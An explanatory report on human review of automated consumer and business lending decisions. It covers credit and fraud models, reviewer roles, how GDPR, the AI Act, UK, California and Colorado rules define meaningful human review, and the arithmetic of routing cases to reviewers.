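# Human review of automated lending decisions, and the fraud and cyberattacks it is meant to catch

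## How an automated loan decision is made and where people review it

Automated lending is the use of software to decide whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and at what interest rate. The central part is a credit model, a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default (stop repaying). Other programs check the applicant's identity, look for signs of fraud, apply the lender's rules and send the money. Lenders usually also have people, called reviewers, examine some applications before or after the decision.

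In this invented example, a lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month, 100 of them fraudulent. Its system automatically approves 5,500, automatically refuses 3,000 and refers the other 1,500 to a person. Reviewers therefore see 15% of applications before the decision and none of the other 85%. The base rate of fraud, meaning the share of all applications that are fraudulent, is 1%, so someone who opened files at random would read about 99 honest applications for every fraudulent one. How many of the 100 fraudulent applications are among the 1,500 referred depends on how well the system picks them out. Credit also has a base rate, which is the share of applications that will default.

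### One application, from intake to repayment

Suppose a nurse applies online to this lender for a three-year loan of $10,000. She spent part of last year on parental leave, and her income fell.

At intake, the applicant enters her income, rent and debts and uploads payslips and bank statements. Software turns these into a structured record. A language model can pull the figures out of the documents, which saves typing but exposes the lender to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document so that the model treats it as an instruction. Staff can correct the record at this point, but any mistake they miss, such as weekly pay entered as monthly, carries through every later stage. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study of German banks by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes front-desk staff who help applicants avoid such errors. These staff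 pass unclear cases on but have no influence on the decision when the automated result is clear.

The identity check compares the applicant's name, date of birth, address and identity document with official records and with the files of a credit bureau, a company that collects people's repayment histories. It returns a match, a mismatch or a doubtful result. If the result is doubtful, an employee may ask for another document or phone the applicant. A synthetic identity, an invented person built from real and made-up personal data, is hard to detect because the real parts match the records.

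The application next goes through the fraud screen, a set of automated checks that flag possible fraud. The checks can use the device she applied on, her phone number, the account that will receive the money, and her recent applications elsewhere. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing by an American online lending marketplace, mentions models that identify loan stacking, where a borrower takes out several loans at about the same time, before any one lender can see the total. If the screen flags an application, a fraud analyst investigates and either clears or confirms the flag. A screen that flags eight out of ten fraudulent applications has a hit rate of 80%, and if it also flags one honest application in twenty, it has a false alarm rate of 5%.

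The nurse's application isn't flagged, so it goes to the credit model. The model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate her probability of default at 7%, meaning that about seven of every 100 borrowers like her would default. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13 European banks, which mainly use models built from decision trees (series of yes-or-no splits on the data) for this step. None of the banks lets a model keep learning after deployment. This keeps the model's behaviour stable and open to audit, but it also means that a flaw recurs in every similar application until someone fixes it. People can correct the data that goes into the model but rarely change the calculation.

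The system then compares the score with the cutoffs, the points at which its decision changes between approving, referring and refusing. The example lender approves applicants below 5%, refuses those above 12% and refers those in between to a reviewer, so the nurse, at 7%, is referred. HIIG found the same arrangement in Germany, in a traffic-light system that sends yellow cases to risk analysts. Lenders also apply policy rules, such as a minimum income or a ban on lending to anyone in bankruptcy, so they can refuse an applicant whom the model rates well.

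The reviewer who takes up the nurse's case can use soft information, meaning facts about a borrower that are hard to put into a database, such as a credible account of a bad year. The nurse is back on full pay after parental leave, so last year's income understates what she earns now. One bank adviser told HIIG about parents on leave for whom a mortgage had seemed out of the question until a caseworker told the adviser to process the application manually. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as approving the nurse if the system had recommended refusing her.

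Wherever the lender puts the cutoff, it will make two kinds of credit error: approving some loans that default and refusing some applicants who would have repaid. If it refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% probability of default, it avoids about ten defaults but loses about ninety good borrowers. The lender can easily learn from the first kind of error because defaults on approved loans show up in its accounts, but it can learn very little from the second because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

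Pricing turns the estimated risk, the amount and the term into an interest rate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how one American online platform does this. The platform first calculates a cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan it expects never to collect. For each period, it subtracts the amount it expects to recover from the principal still outstanding, then multiplies the result by the probability of default in that period. It adds up these expected losses and divides the total by the original loan. In a simplified case, all of the nurse's 7% risk falls in one month, when she still owes $6,000 and the lender could recover $1,000 of it. The expected loss is 7% of $5,000, or $350, which is 3.5% of her original $10,000 loan. The platform then sets a target return that rises with the expected loss. No employee takes part in approval or pricing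 on this platform, but at other lenders an underwriter may adjust the rate within limits.

The lender then sends the nurse a notice of its decision, with the terms if it approves the loan or the reasons if it refuses. An employee may explain the decision to her or reconsider it. After she signs, the system pays the money into her account. Staff can still hold the payment before it goes out, for example if the account details changed after approval. This is their last chance to prevent a loss rather than try to recover one. If identity theft comes to light later, Upstart may have to buy back loans it has sold. It paid $35.6 million under all its buy-back and compensation obligations in the first half of 2026.

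Monitoring continues for the life of the loan. Managers receive reports and warnings based on repayments, complaints and override counts, and can respond by changing a cutoff, retraining the model or switching it off. Upstart, for example, expects its personal loans from several quarters of 2023 and 2024, excluding small-dollar loans, to earn less than the target returns set when the loans were made. The cause may be the model, the economy or both. Because the shortfall is across whole batches of loans, a reviewer looking at one application would have had trouble predicting it.

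### Who reviews, and what they look at

The nurse's reviewer was an underwriter, who judges whether an applicant will repay. A fraud analyst checks whether the applicant is a real person, is the person named on the form, and has told the truth. Someone handling an objection decides whether the lender was wrong when an applicant disputes a decision, often with new documents. These jobs also require different skills. A good underwriter gives weight to a plausible story about a bad year, but a competent fraudster will also have a plausible story.

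HIIG found that several people act at different stages of a lending decision, and that no individual or institution has an overview of the whole process. This differs from the usual picture of one "human in the loop" watching over a machine. A person correcting an odd case by hand may not know which earlier step caused the oddity.

Reviewers can also stand at different distances from the decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human-in-the-loop" for people who take an active part in decisions as the system makes them, and "human-on-the-loop" for people who monitor a system that runs on its own and step in when needed. "Human-in-command" means that people keep the final authority over the system itself. In lending it is worth splitting the on-the-loop role in two, because handling exceptions and supervising totals rest on different evidence:

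- Approving each case: an underwriter signs off every loan, as a bank might require for large business loans.
- Handling exceptions: the system decides the clear cases and people decide the rest. The example lender's 1,500 referrals work this way.
- Supervising totals: nobody opens individual files, and a manager watches approval rates, defaults and complaints across all 10,000 applications.

Some pricing errors are visible only across many loans, so an underwriter reviewing a single file would not see them. Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 loans that the American platform made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The researchers attributed the gaps partly to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers, which meant that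 women paid too much for the risk they posed. The evidence is limited because the platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same data, and because they had to rely on estimates of each borrower's race and gender based largely on names.

Reviewers who open the file can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, as when an underwriter approves a "green" application even though the employer on the payslip closed a year ago. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. For example, after one well-scored borrower defaults, an underwriter might start refusing others whom the model rates just as highly. Some of the bank employees HIIG interviewed did not know whether their system used fixed rules or AI, and HIIG warns that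 such gaps in knowledge lead people either to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. The interviews do not measure how often this confusion changes a decision.

For these reasons, the presence of a reviewer is little evidence that the review is meaningful. A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. One way to check whether a reviewer uses them is to place a seeded case, a test application with a known right answer, in the reviewer's normal queue.

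### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Automation has gone furthest in small consumer loans. In the first half of 2026, 91% of the loans on Upstart's platform were fully automated, with "no human intervention by Upstart". The figure counts only loans made, so it excludes applicants the system refused. It also covers intervention by Upstart's own staff only, while partner banks and credit unions provide part of the money.

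Banks describe a more cautious practice in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which summarises what 13 banks told the European Central Bank between May and August 2025. Their credit models support human decisions, except on small retail loans, where banks often automate the decision. People tend to be more involved in larger loans and more complex products. Fraud models run in real time, and investigators follow up the alerts. All the banks kept people involved in fraud detection, though this could mean oversight after the event, for instance when a client complained. For credit, a few used "human in the loop" to mean only that someone would explain a decision to a customer who asked. These are the banks' own accounts, and Singh and colleagues caution against applying them to the whole sector.

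The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a more recent survey in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% have deployed AI agents (software that can carry out a task in several steps), but only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes. The 9% figure doesn't measure how many firms automate loan approvals, because a lender can approve thousands of loans a day with an ordinary credit model and a cutoff, without using an agent. The respondents also included insurers and investment firms, which may not lend.

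Lending against a home appears to be less automated, but the evidence is limited. StockStory (2025), an investor news service, reported that instant approvals for Upstart's home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against their house, had reached 20% in late 2025. That figure covers only one company's product and does not include mortgages for buying a home.

In business lending, language models first came into use for paperwork. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos (also called credit memos), which set out the case for a loan to the people who approve it. The banks often do this without updating their own rules. This trade-press account is good evidence that the practice exists, but it doesn't reliably show how common it is. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used generative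 AI for credit scoring in 2025, citing development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. But a language model that drafts the memo can influence the decision even if it doesn't score the borrower. If the draft leaves out a fall in the borrower's orders, for example, the reviewer has to go back to the accounts to find it.

### What review is for

Lenders, legislators and regulators want several things from review, and the law makes some of them compulsory.

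- Correct model errors. The underwriter who saw that the nurse was back on full pay was doing this.
- Prevent discrimination, both in single decisions and in patterns like the one in the American audit.
- Stop fraud before the money leaves, including fraud that the screen did not flag.
- Notice a compromised system. If an attacker has altered the model, its data or the documents it processes, the first visible sign may be a run of approvals that makes no sense to an experienced underwriter.
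- Leave someone answerable, so that an applicant, a court or a regulator can ask a person why the lender decided as it did. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning from medicine about this last aim: a person placed in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures of a system that they could neither see into nor control.

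## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Laws in Europe and the United States differ on what counts as real human involvement in a decision and on what legal effect it has. Some regulate only decisions made without it, so they don't cover a lender whose reviewers are really involved. Others regulate the system regardless of who signs the decision, or give a refused applicant a right to a review. The laws that matter most to lenders in December 2026 are the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act, the UK's amended data protection law, California's privacy regulations, and a Colorado act that applies from 1 January 2027.

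### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

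The article doesn't specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 call for oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, a token gesture is not enough. They don't bind a court, but a lender should expect its regulator to start from them.

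The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied a loan applicant's score to a bank, which then refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get an explanation from neither company, because the bureau would say it had made no decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

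The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost every case, so a bank whose reviewers often depart from the score is in a different position. The ruling concerned an outside bureau, but its reasoning suggests that a lender with its own credit model makes an automated decision itself if its reviewers follow the in-house score just as closely.

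The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even where an employee could have made it instead. This would make the contract exception easier to use, but wouldn't settle how much a reviewer has to do. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, so a lender should check whether they have before relying on the new wording.

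### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the people who use it. Annex III lists as high-risk systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. That requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment agreed in 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

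Under Article 14, the company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the lender using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

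Neither article requires a person to examine every application. A lender could comply even if reviewers handle only the exceptions, as long as they can see when the system is going wrong and intervene.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk because, as Arthur Cox explains, a reviewer doesn't change the system's intended purpose. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A lender therefore couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its credit model into a tool that reads documents, a tool that scores them and an agent that applies the cutoff. The Commission put the draft out for consultation and may revise it, but the point about reviewers probably holds either way, because Annex III already defines credit scoring by the system's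 intended use.

### The UK's "no meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, as in credit scoring. The article doesn't specify the knowledge, time or evidence a reviewer needs, though Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

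The larger change is in what happens when a lender fails the test. An impact assessment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a move from prohibiting significant automated decisions to requiring safeguards for them. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), organisations now have more freedom to automate these decisions if they provide the safeguards. A lender must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

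In March 2026 the ICO issued its draft guidance, which covers what makes human involvement meaningful, and planned to publish a final version after consultation. Under its earlier guidance on AI, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should not apply recommendations routinely. This standard is a reasonable one to work to while the new guidance is in draft.

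Surveys don't show how many organisations' reviews would meet the legal test. The ICO cites one in which 84% of AI adopters said they check automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These are the organisations' own descriptions, and checking a document for missing pages could count as a check. The ICO also observes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" because the legal category of automated decisions covers only those made without meaningful human involvement. The label makes no legal difference, so if an underwriter refuses every applicant the software recommends refusing, without looking further, the decisions are still automated.

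### California's three conditions

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027. They cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision, such as whether to provide a loan, without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the conditions for involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
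- analyse the output, along with other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the strength of that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the ADMT rules don't apply to the decision. Otherwise, the business must give notice before using the system and, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

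The conditions don't mention time. During the rulemaking, critics wanted the definition to require sufficient time and resources for review. They feared that businesses would otherwise add a bare minimum of human involvement to escape the rules, as they said had happened under a New York City law on hiring software. The California Privacy Protection Agency kept its wording. In *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects its replies to public comments, the agency said that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of coverage.

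Some commenters instead wanted a looser test that would require reviewers to have the right knowledge but not to review each result. The agency rejected that too, although it confirmed that a reviewer doesn't have to examine "all" information. These replies are good evidence of how the agency will read the rule, but a court could read it differently.

The California test has a limited effect on consumer lenders because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This includes most of what a lender collects for a personal loan. The state law also exempts businesses below certain thresholds of revenue and data use. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) expects Colorado's rules to drive AI policy more generally, because they apply to types of data that California exempts.

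### Colorado's definition and its unfinished rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains the most detailed definition of the five. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Under the act, a meaningful human review is a review by someone the lender designates who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the review, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The act doesn't define primary evidence, but in a loan application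 it presumably means payslips, bank statements and what the applicant told the lender, rather than a score calculated from them.

An applicant can ask for this review after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, if the system "materially influenced" the decision. A system meets this test if its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. The lender must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

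The August draft of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require an independent reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and the lender must protect the reviewer from retaliation. ADMT may not assist in the review. This would rule out a second score, but perhaps not a language model that only summarises the file, because the act's definition of ADMT excludes tools used solely for summarising.

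One example in the August draft seems to set a lower standard for review than the act does. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, the system refuses the application, and the shopper requests a review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. Under the draft, the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. The draft's reasoning is that a reviewer should choose the type of review that could change the outcome, and nothing in this case pointed to missing or unusual information. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that calls for reviewers to consider primary evidence. A lender shouldn't design its process around the example, particularly as the department revised and renumbered the rules in an interim draft of 6 October.

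The interim draft added a presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerns the applicant, the decision-maker has reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The lender can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained underwriter may independently reach the same answer as the model. That is true, and even a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the model. But the lender holds the file notes and system logs, so it is better placed than the applicant to show how its underwriter reached the answer.

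Crenshaw is less convincing in calling the draft's standards for reviewers too prescriptive. Crenshaw argues that the act requires only a trained person with authority to override, but the act also covers the primary evidence, the ban on defaulting to the output, and the information a reviewer needs to understand that output.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the official page for the process, lists a hearing for 26 October and says the office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027. The interim draft kept that starting date. The attorney general has offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but neither this policy nor an earlier court order delays the act. The National Law Review reports that a federal court stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026 in a suit by the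 AI company xAI, but the suit challenged the 2024 law, and the new act removed the duties at the centre of the case.

Banks have no general exemption from Colorado's law. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's guide for financial institutions, notes that the legislature dropped the 2024 law's exemption for banks and credit unions. Lenders can use the refusal notices they already send under federal law if those notices also include what Colorado requires, but they must still offer human review.

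Federal credit law doesn't require a human reviewer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination and requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the use and accuracy of credit reports. A lender can comply with both with fully automated decisions. Supervisors' guidance on model risk covers how banks test and control their models, and doesn't give applicants a right to have a person decide.

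### How the tests compare

The GDPR row includes the 2018 guidelines, because Article 22 itself says so little about the reviewer.

| Law | Knowledge | Information | Authority | Timing | Evidence considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | Not specified separately | Can change the decision | Before the decision, or on request after an automated one | All relevant data |
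| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Training and competence; awareness of automation bias | Enough to interpret the output and know its limits | Can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | While the system is in use | Not specified |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but involvement must be "meaningful" | Before the decision, or on request after an automated one | Not specified |
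| California | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | Before the decision, or on appeal | Output and other relevant information, but not "all" information |
| Colorado | Training for the review | The output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors | Can approve, modify or override | On request, after an adverse outcome | Relevant, available primary evidence |

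No law in the table sets a minimum review time per case, so a lender has to work out how long a competent person would need to consider the evidence that the test requires.

### Fraud checks

Many of these rules don't cover fraud screening. The AI Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, so Article 14 doesn't apply to a system used only for that purpose. Colorado's act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology from its definition of a consequential decision, so an applicant refused there because of a fraud flag probably has no right to a review under that act. This is uncertain because the exclusion ends with "required under state or federal law", which could limit all fraud tools or only the monitoring and reporting controls listed just before it.

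Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement have no general exemption for fraud. An automatic refusal for suspected fraud can harm an honest applicant as much as a refusal for low income, so the lender needs one of the permitted grounds in the EU and must provide the safeguards in the UK. Systems that combine fraud detection with credit scoring are harder to classify, but a lender that feeds fraud signals into its credit-scoring model would be unwise to treat the whole model as a fraud detector.

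None of the five laws requires a person to check each approval before the lender pays out. Lenders lose money to fraud on the applications they approve, so reviews designed only to satisfy these laws could miss most of that fraud.

### When review changes which rules apply

The rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the UK articles and the California regulations do not apply when a lender's decisions get real human review before they are made. This gives the lender a reason to employ reviewers, but also to spend as little as possible on them and describe their work as meaningful.

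The invented example lender has a strong incentive to keep reviews short. If a reviewer spent one minute confirming each of its 3,000 automatic refusals, the work would take 50 hours a month, about a third of one employee's time. At 15 minutes each, it would take 750 hours, or five employees working 150 hours a month. This difference explains why regulators look at what reviewers do, not just whether someone has the job.

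The temptation should now be weaker in the UK, because since February 2026 a lender can openly automate most refusals and keep its reviewers for applicants who ask for a review. Those reviewers might then have 15 minutes per case instead of one minute. But an applicant who doesn't object gets no review, even if the refusal was wrong. In the EU, a lender that automates still has to show that one of the exceptions applies, so it gains more than a UK lender by staying outside Article 22.

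A credit model is high-risk under the AI Act whether or not an underwriter reviews its decisions, so a lender gains nothing under that law by having someone sign each refusal. The lender's incentive is to make oversight work at the lowest cost, which could mean having a few well-trained people watch for errors across many applications.

Colorado's act mostly works the same way, because a score can materially influence a decision even when a person signs it. But the interim draft would let lenders use independent review to rebut the presumption of influence, so they have a reason to record what their underwriters examined. The act also gives lenders a reason to argue that reviewing small loans costs too much to be commercially reasonable. The August draft required them to prove this with specific evidence.

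### Sixty refusals an hour

Suppose the example lender takes the one-minute option. Its reviewer confirms 60 refusals an hour, using the score and a reason code, a short label such as "income too low for amount requested". The reviewer has the authority to override a refusal but cannot see the documents in the applicants' files, including a payslip showing that one applicant, like the nurse, has just returned to full pay after parental leave.

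Under the GDPR, this is very likely a solely automated decision. The reviewer has authority but doesn't consider the relevant data, and the outcome follows the score almost every time. If the score comes from an outside bureau, the SCHUFA ruling means the bureau has probably made an automated decision too. The lender needs an exception and must offer the applicant the safeguards that go with it.

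The UK result on human involvement is probably the same, but the consequences are milder. The lender may continue refusing applications this way if it provides the four safeguards. It cannot use the reviewer's involvement to justify omitting them.

The arrangement fails California's analysis requirement because the reviewer never sees the other relevant information and has no time to use it, even though the reviewer has the authority to change the decision and might know how to read the score. If the state's privacy law covers the applicant's data, the lender is therefore using automated decisionmaking technology and must give the applicant notice and either an opt-out or an appeal.

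In Colorado, the reviewer's confirmation doesn't remove the applicant's right to a meaningful review later. If the applicant asks for one, the lender cannot just have a reviewer look at the same screen for another minute, because the reviewer would again see no primary evidence and could do little but default to the output. The store-card example wouldn't help the lender either, since that reviewer at least checked whether the system had worked.

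From December 2027, the AI Act will require that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output and recognise when to reverse it. This requirement applies to oversight of the whole system, not to this refusal alone. Showing the reviewer only a score and a reason code might be enough if other staff examine samples of full files and can correct the model. If this reviewer is the only oversight, the arrangement probably fails, because nobody could notice that the model has misread a return from parental leave as a low income.

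A one-minute review is sometimes long enough. If the lender refuses an applicant for being under 18, a reviewer who can see the identity document needs only a few seconds to check the date of birth. Reviewing the applicant back from leave takes longer, because the reviewer has to open the payslips, compare them with last year's income and work out whether the loan is now affordable.

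## Choosing which applications a person reviews

The more applications a lender sends to its reviewers, the less time they have for each one. The law leaves most of the choice of applications to the lender, which has to find those where a person is likely to improve the decision. According to *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of routing cases between a language model and people, a selection rule should let few of the system's errors escape review and take up little of the reviewers' time with cases the system already had right.

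### How many reviewers the queue needs

The example lender's 1,500 monthly referrals come from its fraud screen and its credit model. The screen has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 80 of the 100 fraudulent applications and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, or about 14%, a share statisticians call precision. Precision is low because fraud is so rare that even a small false alarm rate produces hundreds of false flags. The other 925 referrals come from the credit model and are borderline cases like the nurse's.

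Suppose a fraud flag takes 20 minutes to investigate and a credit case takes 30. Reviewing the whole queue then takes about 654 hours a month, with about 70% of that time spent on credit cases. An employee who works 150 hours a month might have 120 left for cases after training, meetings and record-keeping, so the lender needs six reviewers.

If the lender employs only two reviewers, they have under ten minutes for each case. They could spend 20 minutes on every fraud flag and 30 minutes on each of 96 credit cases, but the lender would have to decide the other 829 credit cases automatically. Reviewing all 10,000 applications for 30 minutes each would take about 42 people.

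Making the fraud screen more sensitive also adds a lot of work for analysts. At a false alarm rate of 15%, it would flag 1,485 honest applications. Even if it caught all 100 frauds, only 6% of the flagged applications would be fraudulent, and analysts would need another 337 hours to find at most 20 more frauds, or about 17 hours for each one.

### Ways to select cases

The advantage of reviewing every application is that nobody has to predict where the model will fail. This suits a bank that makes a few dozen large business loans a month. For small consumer loans, the 42 reviewers would spend most of their time on applications that nobody would decide differently from the model.

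Reviewing only applicants in a band around the cutoff costs much less, and staff can easily explain the rule. The example lender refers applicants with a default risk between 5% and 12% because a single new fact, such as a return to full pay, could change the decision. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), a paper on fairness in classification, uses the same idea for mortgages, with an "indecision" option for applicants of medium risk. To set the edges of the band, a lender can compare results across a range of thresholds, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does.

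The band's weakness is that it relies on the score being roughly right. If the model puts an applicant's risk at 2% when it is really 20%, no reviewer sees the file. Being close to the cutoff also doesn't mean that a person can help, a point Lykouris and Weng (2024) make in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* about the similar bands that social media platforms use. Suppose the model puts a group of self-employed applicants at 15%, but some are very safe and others very risky, and their accounts show which. An underwriter would do more good reviewing them than reviewing applicants at 8% whose repayment depends on events nobody can foresee.

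Selecting cases where the model's estimate is uncertain deals with part of this problem. Two applicants may both score 15%, but if one has ten years of credit history and the other has three months, the second estimate could easily be wrong. Uncertainty is difficult to measure, however. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, a common measure that is zero when the predicted probability is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of one at 50%. This is a poor fit for a lender whose cutoffs are 5% and 12%. An applicant with a 30% default risk has an entropy of 0.88 and the nurse has 0.37, yet the lender has no doubt about refusing the first. A better measure would be the probability that an applicant's true risk lies on the other side of a cutoff from the estimate.

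Large loans are an obvious candidate for review because mistakes on them cost more. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend matching the degree of human involvement to the risk of the decision, and bank loan approvals are one of their worked examples. They assess the risk in that example but don't measure whether reviewing large loans reduces losses. If loan size alone triggers review, reviewers receive many safe applications, and an applicant who learns the limit can avoid review by asking for slightly less.

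Reviewing all refusals protects applicants from being wrongly refused, an error that a lender rarely discovers for itself. But at 15 minutes each, these reviews would take the example lender 750 hours a month, more than its whole present queue, and would not stop fraud among approvals. The lender could save time by reviewing only refusals whose reason a document could overturn, such as low income in a year that included parental leave.

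Fraud flags are worth reviewing even when only 14% of them are correct, because a fraudster may repay nothing. *DKFraudNet*, a paper on detecting fraudulent users, proposes measuring the smallest share of a ranked list of suspects that staff must review to find a given share of the fraud. The example lender finds 80 of its 100 frauds by reviewing 5.75% of applications. The screen misses the other 20, and if the system approves these at the same rate as other unflagged applications, about 12 will get through without human review. The real number may be higher, since fraudsters try to look like good borrowers.

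A random sample would include very few of those 12. If reviewers opened 100 of the 5,500 automatic approvals each month, they would find about one fraud every five months. The sample is still worth taking because it includes cases that no other rule selects, so the lender can use it to test the others.

Most lenders will need to review a mixture of applications. The example lender could review every fraud flag, the credit cases where a person is most likely to help, a limited group of refusals and a small random sample.

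### Comparing the model's error with the reviewer's

Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for methods that work out from data which cases a model should pass to a person. The basic rule is to refer an application when

M > H + R

where M is the expected cost of the model's error on that application, H is the expected cost of the reviewer's error, and R is the cost of the review. An expected cost is the probability of an error multiplied by what the error would cost.

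In this illustration, the lender makes $600 on a $10,000 loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on one that defaults. A reviewer costs $30 a case, refuses 30% of the applicants who would default, and refuses 10% of those who would repay. If the system doesn't refer a case to a reviewer, it approves or refuses the loan automatically, whichever has the lower expected cost.

| Default risk | Automatic decision | Model's error (M) | Reviewer's error (H) | Review (R) | Gain from referral (M − H − R) |
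|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | $100 | $129 | $30 | −$59 |
| 7% | Approve | $350 | $301 | $30 | $19 |
| 10% | Approve | $500 | $404 | $30 | $66 |
| 20% | Refuse | $480 | $748 | $30 | −$298 |

For the nurse, who has a 7% chance of default, the expected loss from approving is again $350. The reviewer would still approve 70% of defaulters, which costs $245 on average, and would wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, which costs another $56. With these figures, referral saves money for applicants whose chance of default is between about 6% and 13%, close to the band the lender already uses.

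If profit and loss grow in proportion to the loan, the range for a $50,000 loan widens only to about 4% to 13%. A larger loan makes the reviewer's mistakes more expensive as well as the model's, so size alone is a weak reason for referral. Size is a better reason if the reviewer spends longer on large loans and so makes fewer mistakes.

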